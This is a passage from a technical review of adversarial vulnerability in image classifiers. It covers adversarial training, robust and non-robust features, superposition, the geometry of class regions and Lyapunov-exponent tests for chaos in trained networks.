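Networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in their sensitivity to small input changes, depending on their training. Theorems about random weights show that a network can be vulnerable before training, but not that it must remain vulnerable afterward.

### Adversarial training on an unchanged architecture

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of

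max loss(x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label of image x, and the maximum is over every perturbation δ within a size limit. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent. This attack takes several steps along the gradient of the loss, and whenever a step breaks the limit, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. Each round of training attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. With seven attack steps, a round takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

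Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019) and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) each trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in both ways. The first row of the table comes from the 2019 study and the other rows from the 2026 study.

| Attack limit | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, attacked |
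|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.3% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 70.9% |
| 3 gray levels per value | 94.1% | 3.7% | 87.8% | 83.2% |
| 8 gray levels per value | 94.1% | 0.7% | 87.8% | 61.6% |
| 16 gray levels per value | 94.1% | 0.7% | 87.8% | 14.2% |

In the last three rows, the attacker tries to make the network output one particular wrong label. An attacker who accepted any wrong label would probably succeed more often.

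Adversarial training also makes the features harder to move. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to comments on the 2019 paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation could move a layer's features, relative to the typical distance between the features of two images. By this measure, all the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were robust. In ordinary VGG and AlexNet networks, the first few layers were almost as robust, but later ones were not.

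A ResNet-50 can therefore be much less sensitive to small input changes than ordinary training makes it. This raises the question of what networks learn in ordinary training that they don't learn in adversarial training.

### Useful patterns that are easy to alter

According to Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image, and non-robust if it doesn't.

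They also analyze normally distributed classes, for which the most accurate classifier can be fragile. Suppose an image has two values. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first value alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and the second almost always does. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1,000. An attacker can change the predicted class of a typical image by shifting the second value by just over 0.1.

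This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, except that the low-variance direction in their example carried no information about the class, so a better-regularized classifier would have ignored it. Here the direction helps to classify new images, and collecting more data would only confirm that it is useful.

### Learning from mislabeled images

To test whether real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They assigned each training image a target label, added a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.5 that made the network predict that label, and replaced the correct label with the target. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photos with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels.

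In one version, they chose the target at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that relied on the visible content of these photos would call cats deer and score close to zero on the normal test.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
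| Attacked, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the class of unaltered photos. The random version leaves another possible explanation, because an attack can also nudge visible features slightly towards the target. The next-class version rules this out, because its visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues repeated both on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with the random version and 33.4% with the next-class version. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images.

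Unlike the theory of random networks, this offers an explanation for transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data, a perturbation that alters those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The original ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on the normal test.

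They also tried removing the fragile patterns from the data. They altered a randomly chosen photo until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same features as a second photo, then labeled it with the second photo's class. A network trained in the ordinary way on such images had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photos and 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. A network trained on the original photos had zero accuracy under the same attacks. The architecture and training method were ordinary, so the gain in robustness came from the data.

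But the gain is limited. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3 gray levels but only 2.0% at 8. They found that the new network had still learned fragile patterns from the filtered images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples without these useful patterns. The method attacks one ResNet-18 while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep predicting the correct label. Each step follows the sum of two gradients, one for each goal.

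The table compares these examples with standard ones on CIFAR-10. The second column shows how often an attack also made a newly trained network predict the target. For the last two columns, Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment and tested the resulting network against both the correct labels and labels shifted by one class.

| Attack | New network predicts the target | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
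|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 gray levels | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8 gray levels | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the original network at least 98.6% of the time, so avoiding the shared patterns barely reduced its success rate. A network trained on these images learned from their visible content and called cats deer. The second goal may have helped, because it favors perturbations that strengthen the patterns of the correct class.

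Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fit 99.9% of them, and changes of just 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer for almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels forces the network to change its output between very similar images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

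In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They argued that fixing bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile patterns would remain. They also pointed out that, as their account of transfer predicts, Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them learn nothing useful.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define another function that agrees with it on every natural image but differs on images very close to them. This function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features under the definition. Whether a network learns them depends on the network as well as the data. The mislabeled-image experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the definition.

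### Which kind an attack finds

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and compared the copies' average prediction before and after the attack. They divided the change by the typical difference in prediction between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' prediction about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means that it exploits a quirk of one network. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

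| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gray level | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 gray levels | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 gray levels | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 gray levels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 gray levels | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 gray levels | – | – | 3.5% |

The smallest successful attacks on an ordinary network thus mostly exploit quirks, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that all the copies share. Examples that exploit quirks are fragile, as small random crops, rotations and color changes restored the original label for 86% of those built with Nakkiran's method, but for fewer than 5% of standard adversarial examples. The loss around a quirk also rises steeply in random directions. These examples are the closest match to the tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined in 2013.

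Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It removed many of the quirks but didn't make the shared patterns harder to alter. Altering them took about 3.3 gray levels on average with or without it, and about 13 after adversarial training.

The score can't show that the shared patterns come from the data alone, because the copies have the same architecture as the attacked network. A weakness that convolution creates, such as sensitivity to certain waves, would also count as shared.

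### Overlapping concepts

A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own direction in feature space and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when few concepts are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference. But an attacker can slightly activate many concepts at once. Suppose one concept's direction has an overlap of 0.2 with each of 100 others. Raising each of the others by 0.05 raises the reading for the first by 1, although the whole change has a length of only 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about many small contributions from pixels.

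Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input values into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the inputs were more often zero, the networks packed more inputs into each unit and became more vulnerable. With one type of attack, the correlation between packing and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced the packing, so packing and vulnerability affect each other in these networks.

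Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's features from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The features of adversarially trained networks were easier to rebuild, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. This result could also mean that such networks compute simpler features. In the last stage of an ordinary network, attacked images activated an average of 351 dictionary entries, compared with 126 for clean images.

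*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which the correct class is the group of inputs with the largest total. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the training data forced different networks to arrange the classes in the same way.

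They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the change in the scores of uninvolved classes with the change predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Some of this is unavoidable with two units, because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so changing one score changes the others.

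Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512 features, more than enough to keep CIFAR-10's ten classes apart, yet attacks still defeat it completely. Arora et al. (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this test measured only the layer that produces the class scores. Concepts in the network's earlier layers might still overlap.

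### How much of image space a class takes up

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study all the images, natural or not, that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability. They clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after each step and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

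They measure the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4.

For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photos of one class. A second method, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photos. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photos.

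CLIP gives similarities between images and captions instead of class probabilities, so the criterion was a similarity of 0.6. A photo typically reaches 0.3 with a matching caption, and noise reaches 0.25. The ratio was over 135,000, and it was much the same for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". With 32×32 images, the ratio was about 2,650 for both cats and trucks.

These measurements show how widely the samples spread, which isn't the same as the dimension of the region. The region has all 3,072 dimensions in any network that can reach the threshold, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The set of pictures that people would call cats also has full dimension, since a cat with faint noise added is still a cat, and natural photos of cats are a thin slice of that set.

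A sample of a million pure-noise images, the same size as the one used here, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the ordinary network's result is what one would expect if the search hardly changed the starting noise. The result is good evidence that almost any noise image has a confidently classified "cat" close by, but weaker evidence about the region's shape.

### The ellipsoid model and the 18 networks

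Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why a high-dimensional region should be close to every image. The region is an ellipsoid centered on a random point. It extends in d of the D dimensions of image space and is flat in the rest.

A random image differs from the center by a mean square of 1/6 in each dimension. In the D − d flat dimensions, the ellipsoid can't come any closer, so these contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d dimensions, the image is about √(d/6) from the center, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's average radius R counts. The squared distance is therefore about

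(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For CIFAR-10, two random images have an average squared distance of 512. In simulations, the squared distance from an image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 for very flat ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 at the full dimension, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation of 8 gray levels per value has a length of at most 1.7. The model therefore explains why the region is closer when its dimension is higher, but the distance it gives is still too large to account for real attacks.

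The researchers then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, down to a participation ratio of about 250. Their regions were also further from random noise. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero in the least robust networks to about 600. Distances from photos of other classes were slightly shorter, but the order of the networks was similar. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

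Samples from nearly all the regions looked like noise. In the most robust network shown, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced a recognizable deer, dog and horse.

These correlations don't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. A search that starts from noise and ends nearby keeps the noise's high participation ratio, so the sampling method itself links short distances to high dimension. The 90% confidence threshold is also well above the normal range for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photos they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A network that responds steeply to its input would show short distances, high participation ratios and low robust accuracy whatever the shape of its class regions.

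### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks. RobustBench tests its models with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. The last two columns give the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points. Where no figure existed for the same architecture, the first of these columns uses a closely related one.

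| Images and attack limit | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Difference, same or related architecture | Difference, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 gray levels | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 gray levels | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 gray levels | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 |

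The most robust model on CIFAR-10, tested against changes of up to 8 gray levels per pixel, correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. These differences don't isolate the effect of adversarial training exactly, because the ordinary networks came from separate projects with their own training methods, and some of the robust models had extra training data. The extra data would tend to make the loss of accuracy on unaltered images look smaller.

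If ordinary networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, we would expect them to lose some accuracy when they stop using those patterns. In the example with two values, a classifier that stops using the fragile one falls from nearly 100% accuracy to 84%. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution, which adversarial training finds but ordinary training doesn't. How much accuracy a network loses therefore depends on whether the images contain enough robust information to replace the fragile patterns.

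## Tests for chaos in trained networks

Researchers have looked for chaos in trained networks by following a perturbation from layer to layer, mapping finite-time Lyapunov exponents over the space of inputs, and feeding a network's output back into it as input. Differences grow in all three kinds of test, but it is hard to tell whether the growth is chaotic or the network's response is merely steep.

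### Growth across the layers

Kent trained five ResNets and a set of simpler convolutional networks on Food-101, a dataset of photos of 101 kinds of dishes. Kent then used an attack with five gradient steps to find a perturbation of a fixed size that moved a network's class scores as far as possible, and compared the features of the original and perturbed photos at several depths.

Perturbations of size 0.0001 to 32 photos grew about 747-fold between the input and output of ResNet-18. Averaged over 18 layers, this growth gives an exponent of (1/18) ln 747, or 0.368 per layer, a little over half the exponent of the doubling map.

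Kent defines the susceptibility ratio as the change in output divided by the size of the perturbation. The table gives the ratio's geometric mean over many photos and perturbation sizes. The last column expresses this mean as an exponent per layer.

| Network | Susceptibility ratio | Exponent per layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 781 | 0.370 |
| ResNet-34 | 791 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 | 854 | 0.135 |
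| ResNet-101 | 893 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 847 | 0.044 |

All five networks enlarge differences by about the same total factor, however many layers they have. ResNet-152 enlarges them 847 times, only slightly more than ResNet-18 does. If differences grew by a factor of e^0.368 in every layer, ResNet-152 would enlarge them about 10²⁴ times. Kent concedes that this mismatch limits the exponential model and cites earlier evidence that residual connections make networks more robust.

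The simpler networks consist of convolutions, batch normalization and ReLU, with no residual connections, so the effects of successive layers have a better chance to compound. Kent measured these networks with random weights and after training.

| Layers | Random, 32 channels | Random, 256 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 579 | 577 |
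| 4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 92 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96 | 49 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

With random weights, the ratio grows roughly exponentially up to 32 layers, by a factor of about 1.18 per layer. That is close to the 1.21 that mean field theory gives for random fully connected ReLU networks with batch normalization. Kent doesn't explain the dip at 64 layers. It could be saturation, as on the sixth step of the doubling map, or the five-step attack may work less well on such a deep network.

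After training, the ratio no longer grows exponentially with depth. It is already near 580 with two layers, and making the network 32 times as deep raises it only about fourfold. Kent describes the growth as closer to logarithmic. Most of the sensitivity in these trained networks therefore doesn't come from a small factor compounding over many layers.

The ratio is much larger for the trained networks than for the random ones, but the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The random networks received random noise as input, and the trained ones received photos. Training also tends to spread the class scores apart, and the ratio depends on their scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 would make the ratio 10 times as large without changing any predicted label.

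Kent also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. If every weight matrix has d rows and columns and its entries have variance 1, each layer multiplies a difference in its input by about √d, or √(d/2) with ReLU. For a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels, d is effectively 576, so the factor with ReLU is about 17 per layer. But He initialization uses a variance of 2/d, which reduces the factor to 1. The argument therefore applies to networks with very large weights and is little evidence about the networks people train.

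### How the measure of distance affects the result

As mentioned earlier, Kent divides the Euclidean length of a difference by the square root of the number of values. This matters a great deal when the input has far more values than the output. Kent doesn't state the size of the images. If they had the usual 224×224 pixels, the input has 150,528 values and the output has 101, so the choice of measure multiplies the ratio by

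√(150,528/101) ≈ 38.6.

The 747-fold growth is then about 19-fold in Euclidean length, and the exponent falls from 0.368 to 0.165 per layer. If the images were 64×64 pixels, the same 747-fold growth would be about 68-fold in Euclidean length.

Both measures are valid, and Kent's is a sensible way to compare a typical change per pixel with a typical change per class score. But the choice between them can determine whether a layer in a classifier counts as expanding or contracting. This choice doesn't arise in an ordinary dynamical system, where the number of values stays the same.

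In *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024) computed finite-time exponents for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using one photo from each of the 1,000 classes. The exponent was positive for the whole network, for the max pooling near the input and for the four groups of residual blocks, but negative for the average pooling at the end. The exponents were clearly higher than in untrained networks, and Liu and colleagues conclude that "the essence of chaos" is present in modern networks.

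The negative exponent does not depend on what the network learned. For a 224×224 photo, the final pooling layer averages a 7×7 map. Raising all 49 values by 0.01 changes the map by a Euclidean length of 0.07 and the average by 0.01. No other change of that length moves the average further, so the largest stretch is always 1/7 and the exponent is always ln(1/7), or −1.95. By Kent's measure, the same layer has a stretch of 1 and an exponent of 0.

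The max pooling layer can also have a positive exponent without training, because its overlapping windows, like AlexNet's, can double the length of a difference. The exponents of the residual blocks are better evidence that training makes a network expand small differences, but chaos requires more than expansion. In the same study, a trained five-layer fully connected classifier had mostly negative exponents overall, although its first three layers mostly expanded small differences.

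### A stable ratio fits a linear map too

Kent reasoned that a meaningful susceptibility ratio should not depend much on the size of the perturbation. In the experiments, the ratio stayed fairly stable when the perturbation size changed by three orders of magnitude.

A steep linear map would pass this test, since the map from x to 747x enlarges every difference 747 times. A chaotic system also passes as long as the differences stay small. For example, five steps of the doubling map enlarge a gap of 0.01 or 0.0001 by a factor of 32.

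The two cases differ for larger gaps. A gap of 0.1 can't grow 32-fold on a circle where no two points are more than 0.5 apart, so its ratio after five steps is at most 5. The linear map would still multiply the gap by 747. But a ratio that falls as the gap grows wouldn't prove chaos, because the same happens with tanh(747x), a single smooth step from −1 to 1 that levels off for large x.

The stable ratio also doesn't show that the network is linear, because Kent's attack searches for a new perturbation at each size and can change direction when the old direction stops working well. Szymkowiak and colleagues kept the direction fixed and found that the Jacobian's prediction failed at about one gray level.

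The ratio is still a useful measure of sensitivity. Across Kent's networks, its correlation with accuracy under attacks of size 0.01 was −0.911. Kent also divides the distance to the nearest tie between two class scores by the ratio to estimate how large a perturbation a network can withstand. If the distance is 0.47 and the ratio is 25, the estimate is about 0.019. Kent warns that the true safe distance is substantially smaller, because the ratio is an average rather than a maximum. These uses assume that networks with higher ratios are easier to attack, but don't require the networks to be chaotic.

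### Maps of finite-time exponents

A single average doesn't show where in input space a network is sensitive, so Storm and colleagues computed the finite-time exponent λ_L(x) at each input. In their simplest task, each input was a pair of numbers, which let them plot the exponents as a map. The networks were fully connected, used tanh activations, and learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it.

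In narrow, deep networks, large positive exponents formed a ridge along the class boundary. The exponents were low or negative away from the ridge, so the network pulled nearby points of the same class together. In the deepest networks, the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge.

Similar ridges appear in maps of moving fluids, where they separate water that will end up in different places. Storm and colleagues consider the analogy strict. In the network, a small step across the ridge moves an input to the other class.

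As the networks got deeper, the total growth on the ridge leveled off. Storm and colleagues attribute this to training, which requires only enough growth to turn the distance between neighboring training points on opposite sides of the boundary into an output difference of about 1.

Suppose two such points are 0.05 apart and the network must map them to −1 and 1. It has to stretch the gap 40-fold, whether it has 8 layers or 80. The exponent is (1/8) ln 40, or 0.46, with 8 layers and 0.046 with 80. Similarly, in Kent's ResNets, total growth stays nearly constant as layers are added, and the exponent shrinks.

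In the center of the circle, the total growth kept falling in proportion to depth. If both trends continued without limit, the exponent would approach zero on the boundary and a negative number in the center. This is how a system with two stable outcomes and a border between them behaves. Most points in these networks have neighbors that converge with them, whereas in a chaotic system every starting point has neighbors that eventually separate from it.

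The ridges faded as the layers got wider. In a very wide network, the exponent was almost the same at every input because the hidden layers hardly need to change during training. They already spread the inputs out in a space of many dimensions, where a final linear layer can separate the classes. To confirm this, Storm and colleagues froze the hidden layers at their random starting weights and trained only the output layer. The width at which the ridges disappeared grew roughly exponentially with depth.

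The same measurement on MNIST digits used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units. Typical digits had small or negative exponents. Digits with large exponents were more likely to be misclassified, and separately trained networks more often classified them differently. Along the path of an attack that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the decision boundary and fell again on the other side.

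The exponent at the original image is therefore a limited measure of vulnerability, because an image with a low exponent can still be easy to attack if a ridge is nearby. The main experiments also used fully connected networks, and Storm and colleagues leave the extension to ResNets for future work.

### Ridges without chaos

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a ridge doesn't imply chaos. A neural ODE replaces a network's layers with a differential equation that moves the input continuously through space for a fixed time. A residual network resembles an approximation of this motion in discrete steps. In a neural ODE, the number of values stays constant, and in one of the paper's examples the weights do too, so the objections to treating layers as time steps mostly no longer apply.

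That example classified points in two interlocking crescents by letting them flow through the plane for 10 units of time. The map of exponents had a ridge along most of the class boundary, where even the smaller of the two exponents was positive. Despite these positive exponents, the system can't be chaotic, because the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos in any smooth flow in the plane whose rule doesn't change over time. If the system ran forever, every path that stayed in a bounded region would settle towards a resting point, a repeating loop, or a chain of paths that connect resting points.

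Kuehn and Wöhrer write that a positive exponent is "an indicator but not a proof of chaos". They also show that the exponents can change with little effect on the classifier. When they penalized large exponents over all 10 units of time, the exponents dropped almost everywhere, but the class regions stayed nearly the same because the final linear layer compensated. Penalizing them over only the first 2 units had more effect, removing part of the ridge and widening the zone of uncertain predictions with little or no loss of accuracy.

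Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved that whether a ridge appears at all depends on the layer where the exponent is read and on the loss used in training. They considered two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs of equal spread. The ideal class boundary is then a flat surface halfway between the class averages. Let r be an input's distance from it. The ideal probability of one class is

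1/(1 + e^(−αr)),

where α is larger when the classes overlap less. The table shows how strongly an ideally trained network stretches small differences for α = 2.

| Where the stretch is measured | Training loss | On the boundary | At a distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Score before the probability | Squared error | 1 | 0.071 |
| Score before the probability | Cross-entropy | 2 | 2 |

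Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, leads to a score of αr, which rises at a constant rate and has no ridge. The ridge appears only when the last step converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A linear classifier followed by this step has the same ridge, even though it isn't chaotic. Storm and colleagues used squared error for their two-dimensional task. With that loss, the score itself has to level off near −1 and 1, so the ridge already appears in the score.

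With three classes, the stretch of the probabilities can even have a local minimum on the boundary between two of them. Panahi and colleagues analyzed three equally spaced classes and found such a minimum wherever the two classes that share the boundary each have a probability between 1/3 and about 0.38, which happens close to the point where all three classes meet. Small networks trained on such data matched the prediction.

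Stretch in the hidden layers is linked even more weakly to the class boundary. Suppose a network computes two features, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and its output uses only the first. The class boundary is at x₁ = 0, where the two features have a combined stretch of 1.01. At x₁ = 1 the combined stretch is 2.04, but most of it comes from the second feature, which the output does not use.

Panahi and colleagues also trained a small network on the two crescents and then fine-tuned it to concentrate the stretching at the boundary. After continued ordinary training, 19.2% of test points had more stretching in the hidden features than the nearest point on the boundary, compared with 0.12% after the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy. The ridges therefore depend partly on the training method, even when the classification task is the same.

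### Feeding the output back in

Chaos is a property of systems that evolve over time, so to test for it, one can build such a system from a classifier. In *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020) modified image classifiers so that one of their last hidden layers had as many values as the input image. They then removed the final classification layer and repeatedly fed this hidden layer's output back in as the next input.

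This loop applies the same rule at every step and never changes the number of values. It can settle on a fixed state, repeat a cycle, or keep moving chaotically. Feng and colleagues derived an approximate threshold for chaos,

‖J‖/√N = 1,

where N is the number of values and J is the Jacobian of one pass around the loop, evaluated at the average state the loop reaches in the long run. ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in J. Divided by √N, it equals the root mean square of the singular values, so it measures how much one pass typically stretches a random difference. Its logarithm approximates the largest Lyapunov exponent. The condition plays the same role as χ₁ = 1 in the theory of wide random networks.

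For deeper networks, the Jacobian takes too long to compute, so the test was to run the loop hundreds of times from both an image and a very slightly altered copy, then check whether the two states still differed.

In a network with five convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, ‖J‖/√N rose during training. The test loss was lowest after about 5 epochs (passes through the training data), when this ratio was close to the threshold. With further training, the loop became chaotic, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Later, the values in the loop grew without limit, which is possible because ReLU doesn't bound them.

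The loops of a 20-layer ResNet and a 16-layer DenseNet (in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block) were instead chaotic early in training and moved towards the threshold as accuracy improved. Near the threshold, they kept switching between stable, cyclic and chaotic behavior from one epoch to the next.

A 40-layer DenseNet remained in the chaotic phase throughout training. Feng and colleagues then trained it with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and dropout, which randomly switches off units. Both are standard ways to reduce overfitting. The loop moved to the threshold, and the gap between training and test accuracy shrank. They conclude that overfitting is associated with chaos and suggest that patterns learned in the chaotic phase make a network fragile under small perturbations.

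Feng and colleagues use the logistic map, which turns x into rx(1 − x), to explain why networks should work best at the threshold of chaos. As r increases, the map settles into cycles of 2, 4, 8 and more states, until chaos begins at about r = 3.57. A system that can end in any of 8 states preserves 3 bits of information about where it started. The cycles are longest just before chaos begins, so the system preserves the most information there. The researchers infer that a single pass through a network at the threshold is also likely to transmit the most information. However, a classifier's usefulness depends on which information it keeps as well as how much.

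### What the loop leaves out

One objection to this test is that a classifier in ordinary use processes a photo only once. In the loop, it processes its own output from the second pass onward, and that output need not look like a photo. In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2021), three of the same researchers and a new colleague acknowledge that the network doesn't run recurrently and that chaos concerns long-run behavior. They regard the loop as a way to measure a property of the weights.

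But two networks that give every image the same class scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If all the weights and biases in the layer that closes the loop are doubled, and the weights that the final classification layer applies to its output are halved, the class scores stay the same, because ReLU passes the doubling on unchanged. Each pass around the loop now produces an output twice as large, however, so a loop that shrank differences to 0.9 of their size could start to enlarge them to 1.8 times their size.

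Ordinary training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily, so the threshold may still be informative for similar networks trained in similar ways. The follow-up study supports this for a network with a single hidden layer of 784 tanh units, trained on Fashion-MNIST. In this network, the threshold depends almost entirely on the variance of the weights. The variance grew steadily during training, and the test loss was lowest when the variance was near the predicted threshold. Of the weight decay strengths that Zhang and colleagues tried, the one that left the network right at the threshold gave the highest test accuracy.

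This result has a simpler possible explanation. Weights grow during training, and a network that trains too long overfits, so every such network starts to get worse at some weight size. The theory also predicts that size. The match is interesting, but it doesn't show that chaos causes the overfitting.

The loop is even weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations. Feng and colleagues tracked accuracy and loss only on unaltered images, so the link they draw to attacks is an interpretation. Their long-run measure is also mostly independent of the starting image, so it can't be used to identify which photos are easy to attack. A stable loop evidently doesn't protect a classifier, since their 20-layer ResNet ended up near the threshold, often on the stable side, while the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 ResNets described in earlier sections failed almost completely under strong attacks.

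### Detecting attacks with Lyapunov exponents

Some researchers have used Lyapunov exponents to recognize adversarial images before a network classifies them. *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations* (Prabhu, Desai and Whaley, 2018) computes the exponents from the image alone. The method reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit row by row, treats them as measurements of some system over time, and estimates how fast nearby states of that system would separate.

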